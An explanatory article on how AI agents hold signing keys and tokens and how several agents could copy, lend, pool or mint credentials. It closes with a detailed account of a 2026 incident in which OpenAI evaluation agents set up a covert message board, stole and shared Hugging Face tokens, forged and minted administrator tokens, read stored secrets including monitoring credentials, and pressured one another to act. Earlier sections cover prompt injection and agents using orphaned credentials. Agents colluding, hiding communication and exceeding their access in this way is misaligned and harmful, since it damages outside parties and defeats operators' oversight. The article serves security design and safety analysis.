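# Who holds an AI agent's signing keys, and how agents could copy, lend or pool them

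## Keys, tokens and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Coding agents read a repository, run tests, push changes, publish packages and start servers in the cloud. Many of these actions use services that other people run, and those services require proof of who the requester is or what it may do. A credential is anything a service accepts as that proof, such as a password, an API key, a token, a certificate or a signature.

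Agents mostly use credentials designed for people and conventional server programs. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), which proposes a design for agent credentials that has not yet been built, describes the usual practice as letting the agent inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment. Unlike a conventional program, an agent can write and run new code as it works, so it could copy a key, use its own key on another agent's behalf, or combine its permissions with another agent's. Whether it can depends largely on custody, meaning where the key is stored and what else can access it.

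### Key pairs, signatures and challenges

A digital signature rests on a key pair, two mathematically related values. The owner keeps one half secret: the signing key, which most standards call the private key. The other half, the public key, can go to anyone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the rules that federal agencies follow, and under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) most of the approved schemes begin by condensing the message M to a short digest h of fixed length. The signer computes a signature s from h and the signing key d. The verifier computes h afresh from the message it received and tests it against s and the public key Q:

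h = Hash(M); s = Sign(d, h); Verify(Q, h, s) = valid or invalid

Without d, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes for a new message. Anyone who alters M after the signing breaks the match.

This arithmetic does not involve a name. NIST points out that anyone with a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. The verifier needs a separate reason to connect the public key with a party. The owner may have registered the key with the service, or a certification authority may have issued a certificate, which signs the owner's name and public key together. Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Ten Risks of PKI*, thought people read too much into certificates. Even if an authority handles its own keys well, nobody can conclude from that whether to trust its certificate for a micropayment or a million-dollar purchase order. An agent's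 certificate likewise ties a key to a name but does not establish what the agent may do, so that has to be specified separately.

Anyone who records a signed message can also send it again, and NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity terms does not include replay protection among the things signatures provide. The usual remedy is challenge and response, in which the service sends a nonce (a value it has not used before), the client signs it, and the service checks the signature with the public key it has on file. A recorded response will not work the next time because the nonce will be different.

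### API keys, bearer tokens and signed tokens

An agent often presents a secret string instead of signing anything. One such string is an API key, a fixed string that a service gives to a customer's program to send with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity by two staff members, explains that an API key does not prove identity, since any person or program that gets hold of it can call the service, and that it tends to give access to everything the service offers.

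A bearer token works on the same principle, usually with limits. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a key. The service that creates the token is its issuer. The service that checks it and decides whether to act is the relying party, and one company may run both. A relying party refuses a token that has expired or whose scope (the list of things it permits) does not cover the request.

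Agent tools often rely on strings of this sort. Ganesan quotes figures from the security firm Astrix, which analysed 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Astrix found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a framework for issuing tokens with a defined scope and expiry.

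Many issuers write the limits into the token itself. The common format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015) defined in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*. A signed JWT has three parts: a header that names the signature algorithm, a set of statements called claims, and a signature over both. The claims can include the issuer, the subject (the party the token is about), the audience (the services that should accept it) and the expiry time. Bertocci, in *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, adds a scope claim and lists the checks a relying party must make. The relying party must confirm that the issuer is the one it expects, that the audience includes the relying party itself, that the signature matches the issuer's published keys and that the token has not expired. A token with an expiry claim can still last for months. Bertocci's sample token expires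 about 245 days after it is issued, while Jones and Hardt's sample lasts an hour, though both are only illustrations.

The issuer signs a JWT once, when creating it, and whoever presents it signs nothing. A plain JWT is therefore still a bearer token, which anyone who holds it can use, though nobody can alter its terms. A key-bound token also requires a fresh signature from the presenter. The issuer's signing key, called the issuer key, matters far more than any one token. Relying parties accept signatures from every key the issuer has published, so Bertocci notes that an attacker who compromises any one of those keys can sign tokens that they will accept as valid. Jones and colleagues say a sound trust decision typically requires that the named issuer verifiably controls the key.

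### What runs where

The model usually runs on its provider's servers. It takes in text and returns text, including tool calls, which are requests to do things like run a command or open a file. The agent runtime is the trusted program that launches the agent, connects it to the model and passes on the tool calls. The agent process carries them out. It consists of the model-directed program, its shell and every subprocess the shell starts, such as a compiler, a test suite or a publishing tool. The services that the agent calls are outside this process. Ganesan also counts everything the model-driven process spawns as part of the agent, and treats all of it as untrusted.

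On a laptop, the runtime and the agent process may both run under the developer's user account, in which case a command the model requests can read the same files as the runtime. A prompt instruction to leave a file alone can make the model less likely to open it, but doesn't block access. Ganesan identifies a recurring failure in the incidents he reviews: safeguards run inside the process they should constrain. He would run the key-holding program outside the agent's user account or sandbox.

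| Place | What could lie there |
|---|---|
| Model provider's servers | Any key that appears in text the model reads; credentials the provider stores for customers |
| Agent runtime | The API key for the model; tokens it attaches to tool calls |
| Agent process, shell and subprocesses | Tokens and signing keys in files, environment variables or memory |
| Broker (a separate service that uses credentials for the agent) | Tokens and signing keys the agent never receives |
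| Hardware module | Signing keys that the device will use but not reveal |
| Issuer | The issuer key |
| Relying party | Public keys, and the means to recognise tokens |

Keys also move from one row to another by accident. If a subprocess prints a token to the screen, the runtime may send that output to the model as text, which leaves a copy on the provider's servers. NIST staff report that API keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs.

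### One release, published two ways

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a package and release the new version through a registry, the service other programmers use to download it. The registry has given the developer a bearer token with permission to publish, and the token is stored in a configuration file in the home directory.

The model outputs the publish command, and the runtime passes it to the shell. The publishing tool, running as a subprocess of the agent, reads the token from the file and sends it to the registry with the package. The registry checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and scoped to cover this package, then publishes the package and logs the developer's account and the time. Any other program that had read the file could have made the same request from any machine, and the registry would have logged the same account.

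To make the same release with a signing key, the developer first registers the public key with the registry. When the agent asks to publish, the registry replies with a nonce. Whatever holds the signing key then signs a single message containing the nonce, the package's name and version, and a digest of its contents. The registry verifies the signature, checks that the nonce is the one it just sent, computes the digest of the package it received, and publishes if everything matches. An eavesdropper can't reuse what they capture, because the signature is valid only for this package and this nonce.

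How much this improves on the token depends on where the signing key was stored. A key file in the same home directory as the token is just as easy to copy, and the copy works just as well elsewhere. If a broker or a hardware module does the signing, the agent process can get signatures without having the key, but it can still request signatures on the wrong things.

### What a valid signature proves

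A valid signature proves that someone or something used this key on this message. If the message includes a fresh nonce, the signature also proves that the key was used after the service sent the nonce. Under the NIST standard, given proper assurances about the key pair, a verified signature also means that the owner signed. That holds only while nobody else can use the key. The standard defines the owner as the entity *authorized* to use the key, but with agents, others can easily be able to use it too. In the release above, the owner on record is the developer. The parties able to use the key may include the agent, a test script that the agent ran, and a second agent whose requests the first one carries out.

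A signature does not record which process requested it. Ganesan concedes that although the hardware in his design keeps a key from being copied, most desktop operating systems cannot attest which process requested a signature. He instead uses a software check on which program launched which, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat it. The reason for a request is even harder to establish, because an agent produces an equally valid signature whether it publishes because the developer asked or because of a sentence hidden in a bug report.

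Passkeys, the per-site login keys stored on phones and laptops, require a human gesture, such as pressing a button, at every use. NIST describes this proof of intent as a countermeasure against malware that logs an attacker in through the user's own device. An unattended agent has nobody to make the gesture. The developer could approve each request from a phone, but NIST staff expect that people who get too many prompts will click "allow" by reflex.

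### Four threats

Agents read bug reports, web pages and other people's code, and an attacker can hide instructions in that material for the agent to follow. This is called prompt injection, and the attacker does not need access to a key. In a 2025 case that Ganesan summarises, an agent held a single token for every repository its user could reach on the code host GitHub, and planted text led it to publish private material. Hiding the token from the agent would not have prevented this, because the agent used it in the ordinary way. A token for fewer repositories would have limited the damage.

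An attacker who runs hostile code on the same machine, by contrast, wants a copy of the credentials. A malicious package runs with the developer's permissions and can read the same files as the agent. Ganesan cites malicious releases of the build tool Nx, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines in 2025. He also cites the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026, which used stolen publishing tokens to release infected versions of the victims' own packages. Those tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine.

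An agent may also exceed its task without any attacker involved. NIST staff write that even a tightly restricted agent may find orphaned credentials (valid ones that nobody manages any more) and use them to escalate its privileges. Their post gives no example and draws on public comments and talks with industry, so this is an informed warning rather than a finding. Ganesan's threat model includes only outside adversaries, but much of his design should still apply, since it already treats the agent process as untrusted.

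His model does not include several agents acting together as an adversary. One agent could copy its token to another, sign on the other's behalf, or pool its permissions with the other's. An agent with access to an issuer key could also mint new credentials. Every credential may be genuine and every request within scope, so a relying party that checks them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

Sharing credentials first weakens attribution, because a log entry identifies a credential, and the credential identifies an agent only if no other agent could have used it. JWTs can make even the credential hard to identify. Where a person has granted the access, Bertocci recommends using that person's identifier as the subject, so two agents working for one developer through the same client software can hold tokens with the same subject and client name. A serial number distinguishes the tokens but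 not the agents presenting them. NIST staff want every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, which would distinguish the two agents in the log unless one signed for the other.

Operators usually want to stop an agent, but revocation only cancels a credential. If the operator shuts down the release agent, any token it has already passed on still works until it expires or the issuer cancels it. Cancelling the token disables every copy, but an agent that had only borrowed signatures keeps its own credentials and can look for another lender. Tokens minted with a stolen issuer key are harder to deal with. Relying parties that can't tell them from legitimate tokens must stop accepting the key, which also disables honest holders' tokens.

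Limits on authority have a similar weakness, because issuers set them separately for each credential. A company may let one agent write code and another publish it, so that neither can release its own unreviewed work. If the two cooperate, they can combine their permissions to release unreviewed code. Ganesan requires an agent that delegates a task to pass on only a subset of its own authority. This limits each hand-over, but not what two agents with separate authority can do together. A broker that held both keys could refuse to publish code that nobody had reviewed. If each agent holds its own key, the registry would have to refuse instead, and it may have no record of the review.

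## Copying, lending, pooling and minting credentials

Suppose the coding agent and the publishing agent cooperate to release unreviewed code. The publishing agent can give its key to the coding agent, or it can keep the key and publish whatever the coding agent sends. Shutting down the publishing agent stops the releases only if it hasn't shared its key.

Copying means that a second party obtains the key or token itself and can use it alone, while the original holder still has it. Lending means that the holder keeps the key but uses it for another party's purposes. Pooling means that several holders combine their credentials so that the group can do what no member could do alone. Minting means using an issuer key to create new credentials that relying parties accept as valid.

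| | Who has the key afterwards? | Who can act once the original holder stops? | What does revocation achieve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The original holder and the recipient | The recipient | It disables every copy, including the rightful holder's |
| Lending | Only the original holder | Nobody, with that key | It ends the loan, but the borrower keeps its own credentials |
| Pooling | Each member has its own key, or several have copies | Members with copies can continue; members who relied on a loan cannot | It breaks every combination that needs the revoked credential |
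| Minting | The minter has the issuer key or can use it | The minter, and anyone to whom it gave a new credential | Cancelling one token achieves little while relying parties still accept the issuer key |

Pooling can happen through either copying or lending. Jason Holt (2002), who had designed a system for proving facts such as student status anonymously, gave an example in a mailing-list post headed *patent free(?) anonymous credential system pre-print*. Alice buys a cinema ticket with her own student card and Bob's senior citizen's card, and gets both discounts. Bob may have given her his card, or he may be secretly answering the cinema's checks for her. Stefan Brands (2002), replying under the same heading, pointed out that discouraging lending differs from preventing pooling. Someone who borrows a single credential and uses it alone has pooled nothing. *Privacy and Data Protection by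 Design* (2015) conflates the two. It defines non-transferability as stopping one party from using a credential issued to another, then restates this as stopping users from pooling credentials. A cinema that let Alice in on Bob's card alone would fail the original definition, even though no credentials were pooled.

Lending can cover one request or everything the key permits. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, a cryptocurrency wallet that lets several people use a key none of them has, express this as a function:

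Γ(P, m, st) = 1 if party P may obtain a signature on message m when the system is in state st, and 0 otherwise

The state can include past signatures, so a rule could limit A to one signed payment per day. If Γ is 1 for every message, the borrower has as much authority as the holder while the loan lasts.

A loan can also leave another credential behind. If B signs a login challenge for A and passes on the bearer token that the service returns, A can use the token without B's help, even after B stops signing. B has lent the key, but A has a copy of the token, so the questions in the table need separate answers for each credential. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) notes that tying a credential to a device does not stop the owner from lending the device to a friend. The friend never obtains the key, but can use it unaided until the owner takes the device back.

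Revoking a token disables every copy at once, but a holder who lends access can withdraw it more selectively. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe how Alice can lend Bob access to a resource through a forwarder, a small program that passes on his requests. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob and anyone he gave it to lose access, but Alice keeps her own.

Minting can confer more authority than copying. A copied token permits only what the original permitted, but whoever mints a token chooses its subject, scope and expiry, within the limits of what the relying party accepts from that issuer. Issuers mint tokens routinely and legitimately, but it is dangerous if anyone else can.

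### Three agents with three permissions

A company might have three agents. Agent A is allowed to read customer records, B to send payments and C to publish packages. Each agent has its own credential, and each service checks only that the credential is valid and covers the request.

| | A can | B can | C can |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Read records | Send payments | Publish packages |
| After full copying | Read, pay and publish, alone | Read, pay and publish, alone | Read, pay and publish, alone |
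| After B lends to A | Read records, and have payments sent while B agrees | Send payments, its own and A's | Publish packages |
| After A and C pool by lending | Read records, and have C publish them | Send payments | Publish packages, with records from A inside |

Suppose the company notices strange payments after full copying. The payment log shows B's credential, so the operator shuts down B. A and C can still make payments, and the log will still show B's credential. Revoking that credential stops the payments, including B's legitimate ones, until the issuer gives B a new one. All three agents can still read records and publish.

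If B has only lent its key, shutting B down ends the payments. But nothing in the log links A to them, and A is still running and still has its own credential. The operator may conclude that B was faulty and replace it with a new agent, which A can then approach.

When A and C pool their credentials, A reads the customer records and C publishes them inside a package. C could not have read the records itself, and A could not have made them public unless it had another way to send data out. Both logs are accurate and may look normal. Revoking either credential prevents another leak by this route but does not remove the records already published.

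Three credentials allow four combinations of two or more (three pairs and the full set). For n credentials the number is 2ⁿ − n − 1, or 1,013 for ten credentials. Most of these combinations will be pointless or harmless, and some will be the reason the company has several agents. For example, agent A might look up a customer who is owed a refund so that agent B can pay it. But an administrator who sets limits one credential at a time has not considered any of the combinations.

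A relying party can resist pooling only if it knows about both credentials. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (Rufini and Visconti, 2026) defines pooling resistance for identity wallets as a service's ability to tell whether the credentials presented together belong to one person. That ability would help Holt's cinema but not the company, because the records database receives only A's credential and the registry receives only C's.

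### Counting who holds what

A table with a row for each agent and a column for each credential makes the effect of copying easy to count. Put a 1 wherever an agent holds a credential. If n agents start with one distinct credential each, there are n ones. After full copying every cell contains a 1:

agent-credential pairs before copying = n; after full copying = n × n = n²

Three agents go from 3 pairs to 9, and a hundred agents go from 100 to 10,000.

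Stopping one agent removes a row, leaving n(n − 1) pairs. Every column still has n − 1 ones, so every credential is still in use. Before the copying, stopping an agent would also have taken its credential out of use. Revoking one credential empties a column, so all n agents lose it. To cut off the whole group, the operator has to stop every agent or revoke every credential. If one agent is still running and the operator has revoked nothing, that agent still has all n credentials.

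Lending needs a second table, with a 1 wherever an agent can get a credential used, whether or not it holds the credential itself. If all n agents lend to one another, this table also has n² ones, although the table of holdings still has only n. Stopping one agent removes both its row and its column, because its credential can no longer be used. This leaves (n − 1)² pairs, which with three agents is 4, compared with 6 after copying.

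Copying also gives thieves more places to steal a credential from. Suppose 100 agents hold one credential each, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of leaking whatever it holds. If every agent copies all the others' credentials, the chance that a given credential leaks rises from 1% to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a leak from any one agent exposes all 100 credentials.

Tables like these show access at a single moment. Miller and colleagues object to comparing security systems by such a table alone, because it omits the rules for how access spreads. In the design they favour, a program can pass access only to a program it can already reach, and the system handles permissions separately from ordinary data. But agents' tokens and exportable keys are strings, so any channel that carries text between two agents can carry them. Separating the agents therefore limits the number of pairs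 they can reach. A hundred agents in ten groups of ten, with no channel between groups, can reach at most 10 × 10² = 1,000 pairs.

### Which transfers are ordinary practice

An administrator who installs one key on fifty servers has copied it, and so has an agent that posts its key for other agents to take. Whether a transfer is misconduct depends on authorisation, meaning that someone entitled to grant the access granted it to this party for this purpose. Noticing and undoing a transfer depends on traceability, which requires records of who used the credential and for whom. Publishing the customer records is unauthorised even though A and C each had permission for their own part, because nobody had permitted the combination.

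Many transfers are harder to judge. A parent agent that hands its own token to a subagent has copied it, and this is common. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply OAuth to agents unmodified either have the agent replay the user's token or give it a broad static API key, and both destroy accountability. *AIP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for delegation between agents, claims that when one agent delegates to another, no mechanism verifies the delegator's authority, limits the recipient's scope or records the hand-over. This fairly describes a parent that simply passes on its token, but it is too broad as a general claim because some issuers can do all three.

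Copying the parent's token to a subagent probably does little extra harm if the subagent does part of the parent's task on the same machine and ends when the parent ends. It matters more if the subagent needs less access than the parent or outlives it. It is also often unclear whether the developer authorised the copy, because someone who asked for a bug fix may never have considered whether subagents could have the token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that agents which start further agents create complex chains of authorisation with no clear way to narrow scope at each step.

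If an issuer approves, a subagent can get a new token that names both the user and the agent acting for that user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls this "delegation", and uses "impersonation" for a token that makes the agent indistinguishable from the user. With delegation, the subagent doesn't need a copy of the parent's token, and the relying party can record who acted for whom. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes that an agent's human owner issue it a similar credential, with an expiry date and a way to revoke it early.

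Revoking a credential doesn't always end an agent's access. Under the token-exchange standard, cancelling the original token need not cancel the one issued in exchange for it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent authorisation remains valid. That seems right if two managers have each authorised the agent, but it means the agent may keep working after one of them withdraws permission.

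Some operators give one key to many instances of the same model. OpenAI did so for many of its research workloads, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). One credential and n instances form n credential-instance pairs, all of them authorised. But a log of credentials can't show which instance made a request, and revoking the key to stop one instance stops them all. The instances are best treated as separate agents even though they share a model, because they have different tasks and read different material, so a prompt injection may reach one instance and none of the others.

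An agent that signs text another agent wrote may just be doing its job, as when a release agent signs other agents' code. If the release agent checks that someone has reviewed the code, and refuses to sign when nobody has, it is exercising its own authority. If it signs whatever arrives, it has lent its key to anyone who can send it a message. In the notation of *Liquefaction*, Γ is 1 only for reviewed code in the first case and for everything in the second.

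The release agent may also believe that it is following its rules while another agent misleads it. Miller and colleagues use the established term "confused deputy" for a program manipulated into misusing its authority. A release agent misled in this way lends its authority without consenting to it. Brands observed that signatures serve as lasting evidence against whoever made them, so a release agent that signs carelessly will take the blame for other agents' code.

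A later run may also find a key that an earlier run left behind. This is copying, even though the two runs never communicated and the first may have stopped before the second started. Shutting down the earlier run therefore won't prevent later runs from using the key unless the operator also revokes it. It is ordinary practice for an operator to leave a key in an agreed place for the next scheduled run. But if the earlier run had no right to the key, the later run has none either, whether or not the earlier run left it deliberately.

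The consequences are worst with an issuer key. In one of OpenAI's later runs, for example, agents found a signing key from earlier activity and used it to mint an administrator token. Minting without the issuer's agreement is harmful in itself, because only the issuer can authorise a new credential and the relying party's log will show whatever name the minter put in the credential.

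## How OpenAI's agents shared credentials in 2026

OpenAI was testing the agents that minted that administrator token on 19 July 2026. By then, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and had passed credentials to one another on an improvised message board. OpenAI published its technical report on the incident on 26 August, the same day as an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

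By one count, roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most never used the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells.

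### The evaluations and the evidence

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It ran the test in sandboxes without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber work.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, but Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions, which told agents to use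 only the specified flaw.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product. This could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier rate. OpenAI measured this drop itself, and the figure covers only attacks on infrastructure. An agent can pass on a token it has found without attacking anything, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for that.

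The outside review also had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report, though they say they note every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that it misled them. But they traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 board messages to the agents that wrote them, so the scale of the activity is better established than the agents' motives. Their review stops at 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the events of 19 July.

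The main credentials changed hands in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Credential | Who used it next | Kind of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From May | Shared credential for OpenAI's package repository | Every workload that OpenAI gave it to | Copying, by OpenAI itself |
| 26 June | Administrator token for the repository | A second agent | Lending of the issuer key, then copying of the token |
| 10 July | Hugging Face users' tokens | Agents in later evaluations | Copying |
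| 11 July | Credentials from Hugging Face's live servers | Separate runs and a second model | Copying |
| 11–13 July | Keys to Hugging Face's private network and code | Agents that downloaded source code | Probably pooling, by way of copying |
| 12 July | Hugging Face signing material | An agent on an outside machine | Copying, then minting |
| 13 July | The repository's issuer key | Agents that made themselves administrators | Copying, then minting |
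| 19 July | A leftover copy of that issuer key | Agents from another model | Copying, then minting |

### One repository credential for many workloads

OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software from Artifactory, a package repository the company hosted internally. Many separate training or evaluation jobs had the same Artifactory credential by design. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the repository asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. OpenAI says the agents built this message board with the shared credential and without exploiting a vulnerability.

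OpenAI itself had copied the credential. Giving each workload a separate credential would have made the notes traceable, but it would not have prevented the board, because every agent would still have had access to the same repository. Keeping the credential out of the agents' reach in a broker or a hardware module would not have prevented it either, because the agents only needed the credential to be used on their behalf. To prevent the board, a broker would have had to recognise the notes and refuse to store them. Even restricting the agents to reading may not have been enough, since OpenAI's own timeline describes the shared credentials as "reader" credentials.

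On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used the shared credential to become administrators. A flaw in Artifactory caused it to sign an administrator token for an agent not entitled to one. A second agent then used the token to create a lasting user account. OpenAI's timeline lists two such accounts.

In the first part, Artifactory was a confused deputy that signed a token for the agents. This resembles minting, but the agents did not have the issuer key. Moving that key into a hardware module would not have prevented this, because the module would have signed the same token. A short expiry on the token would have helped only until the agents had created their accounts.

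OpenAI's responders found the board on 27 June, after an alert about unusual network activity, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and brought a rebuilt repository online. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication.

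The rebuild erased the old board and closed the known route from ordinary user to administrator. But OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were leaving messages again, this time as directory names. Wijk and colleagues explain that this needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. Over 50 agents were using the main board within a few hours of the first message on it.

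The channel therefore remained open after the credential was removed. On 9 July the repository also issued access tokens valid for a year to requesters that had not logged in. The agents later tried to turn this into administrator access but failed, so part of the repair held for a few days. Individual credentials would have helped OpenAI see who was writing if it had also closed anonymous access.

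### User tokens posted to the board

On 9 July an agent found a restricted Hugging Face dataset that it thought might be useful and asked on the board about credentials. Another agent, which called itself 38148c, took up the search and on the morning of 10 July found Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset. It confirmed that they gave write access and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 tokens, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. The outside team had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither account explains the difference.

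This was the simplest form of copying, and it let the agents choose among identities. One agent used a particular stolen token to request access to a dataset because its account looked more established, so the owner seemed more likely to approve the request.

No change to the custody of OpenAI's own keys would have affected this step, because the tokens belonged to other people and were already public. The agents could not have used key-bound tokens unless the owners had also exposed the bound keys. Short-lived tokens would probably have expired before anyone found them. Keeping the owners' login keys in a hardware module would not have helped, because the module protects the login, not a bearer token that the service has already issued.

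The agents had also used strangers' tokens before the July attack. On 13 May, one used an exposed Hugging Face token to look for its missing file, and on 26 May others found six more and used them to create a repository on the site. The May activity shows that agents would use a stranger's token outside ExploitGym, though OpenAI has no evidence connecting it with the July attack.

### Production credentials and a second model

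At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained credentials from one of the production servers that run Hugging Face's live service. By 05:04 they were on the board. A separate evaluation run used one of them to obtain credentials for cloud storage, then reported on the board that the new ones worked too.

An agent running on the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took a copy of a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Cancelling the credential would have ended this access, but stopping every agent on the research model would not have.

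Hugging Face's server had held credentials in the settings of the running process. If a broker had held them instead, the agent that read those settings would have found no credentials to post. But this protection might not have lasted the day, because by 16:07 agents were running their own commands on production servers and could have asked the broker for anything those servers were allowed to request. They would then have been borrowing the credentials, and would have lost them when Hugging Face took the servers back.

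Limits on the scope of credentials worked in at least one case. A GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single machine in one of Hugging Face's clusters. It could read information about that machine, but the cluster refused its requests for wider listings and for stored secrets. The same limits would have applied whether the agent had copied the credentials or borrowed them. Another agent got further by using a server's credential to find a secret for the tool that manages access to the clusters. It used that secret to list about 54 destinations and gain read-only access to a full inventory of one cluster.

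The closest case to pooling involved two keys that Hugging Face had stored among its cluster secrets. One gave access to code repositories and the other to the company's virtual private network, which the repositories' network protections relied on. Agents used the network key to connect a machine outside Hugging Face to the network, then downloaded source code that was not accessible from the internet. OpenAI does not identify who found each key, so it is unclear whether two agents pooled their keys by copying them or one agent stole both.

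Binding the network key to approved machines would have kept the outside machine off the network. Storing the keys separately would have made more work for the agents, but they could still have combined the keys once both had leaked. OpenAI similarly concludes that agents can combine credentials and permissions into routes that are hard to see when defenders assess each weakness separately.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company revoked and rotated the affected credentials and tokens. One agent found that a token had stopped working and used the board to tell the others. The attack had shrunk by then because a large fraction of the agents had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why they stopped.

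### Signing keys that outlived the runs

The agents also took signing material from Hugging Face's production systems. On 12 July an agent used a token forged with this material to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The agent was working from a machine that another customer had rented from the cloud company Modal.

The user could not have prevented this, even by keeping their own credentials in a hardware module, because the forged token did not depend on those credentials. If Hugging Face's issuer key had been non-exportable, the agents would have had to request each token through a system with permission to use the key. They might still have done that while they controlled production servers, but not after Hugging Face shut them out.

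On 13 July, agents returned to OpenAI's own repository. They ran code inside the rebuilt Artifactory, copied its issuer key and created an administrator token that Artifactory accepted. Half an hour later they used the token to list users, groups and permissions. A copy of the key also went to an external site.

Unlike on 26 June, the agents now had the key itself. A hardware module would have prevented them from taking the key, but they could probably still have requested signatures while their code was running inside Artifactory.

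Six days later, on 19 July, agents from a different internal model, in a separate evaluation run, searched parts of the Artifactory cache that anyone could read without logging in. They found stored signing-key material, the means to decrypt it and code for making tokens, all left by the earlier activity. They decrypted the key, minted a new administrator token and regained control of the repository.

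OpenAI does not say whether the earlier agents left the material for others to find. Stopping those agents would not have protected the repository. Replacing the issuer key would have made the leftover copy useless, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. Giving each agent separate credentials would have done little against a minted token.

OpenAI observes that agents able to create new administrator credentials did not need to maintain permanent access to the system. On 19 July, the agents also went well beyond the repository, using tokens and cloud credentials from a compromised machine to read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI stored them. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The service kept the secrets out of ordinary files, but anyone with the right access could still retrieve usable copies. A broker would have prevented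 this copying, though the agents might still have been able to borrow the secrets through it.

During the clean-up, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts its models had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. Cancelling the minted token would have left those accounts working.

The stolen credentials also helped identify the attackers. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had saved to an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then realised that the two companies were looking at the same incident. The match identified the attackers as OpenAI's agents but did not show which individual agents were involved.

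### Why the agents shared

OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It later found that agents had sometimes improvised other ways to communicate during training, even with the tool switched off, and believes this behaviour resulted from the collaboration training. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

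On the board, agents usually shared information and methods without clear benefit to their own tasks, and they rarely made explicit trades. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Nearly all wanted information about how the test was scored, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or returning a favour. The labels overlap, and the researchers had no time to check them closely.

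A few agents showed some restraint. One avoided using a key to reboot or delete Hugging Face's running servers, but kept using other stolen credentials. Another considered reporting some exposed credentials, then reasoned that this was not its task.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Agent 53927, which had little of its budget left, agreed to try to force a reset of its own environment and promised to report the result. Its transcript ends soon after the attempt, and it never reported back. Other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test. In later experiments, recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets and pressured those that hesitated. One agent, KAM1196A, tried to delay by two hours and was told to honour its commitment. It apparently decided to go ahead, but the investigators did not confirm that it did.

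Many of these agents thought their tasks could no longer succeed, so they often had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting it because it judged the risk to its task too high. The agents would accept losses to help the group, but some weighed those losses against their own chances of success.

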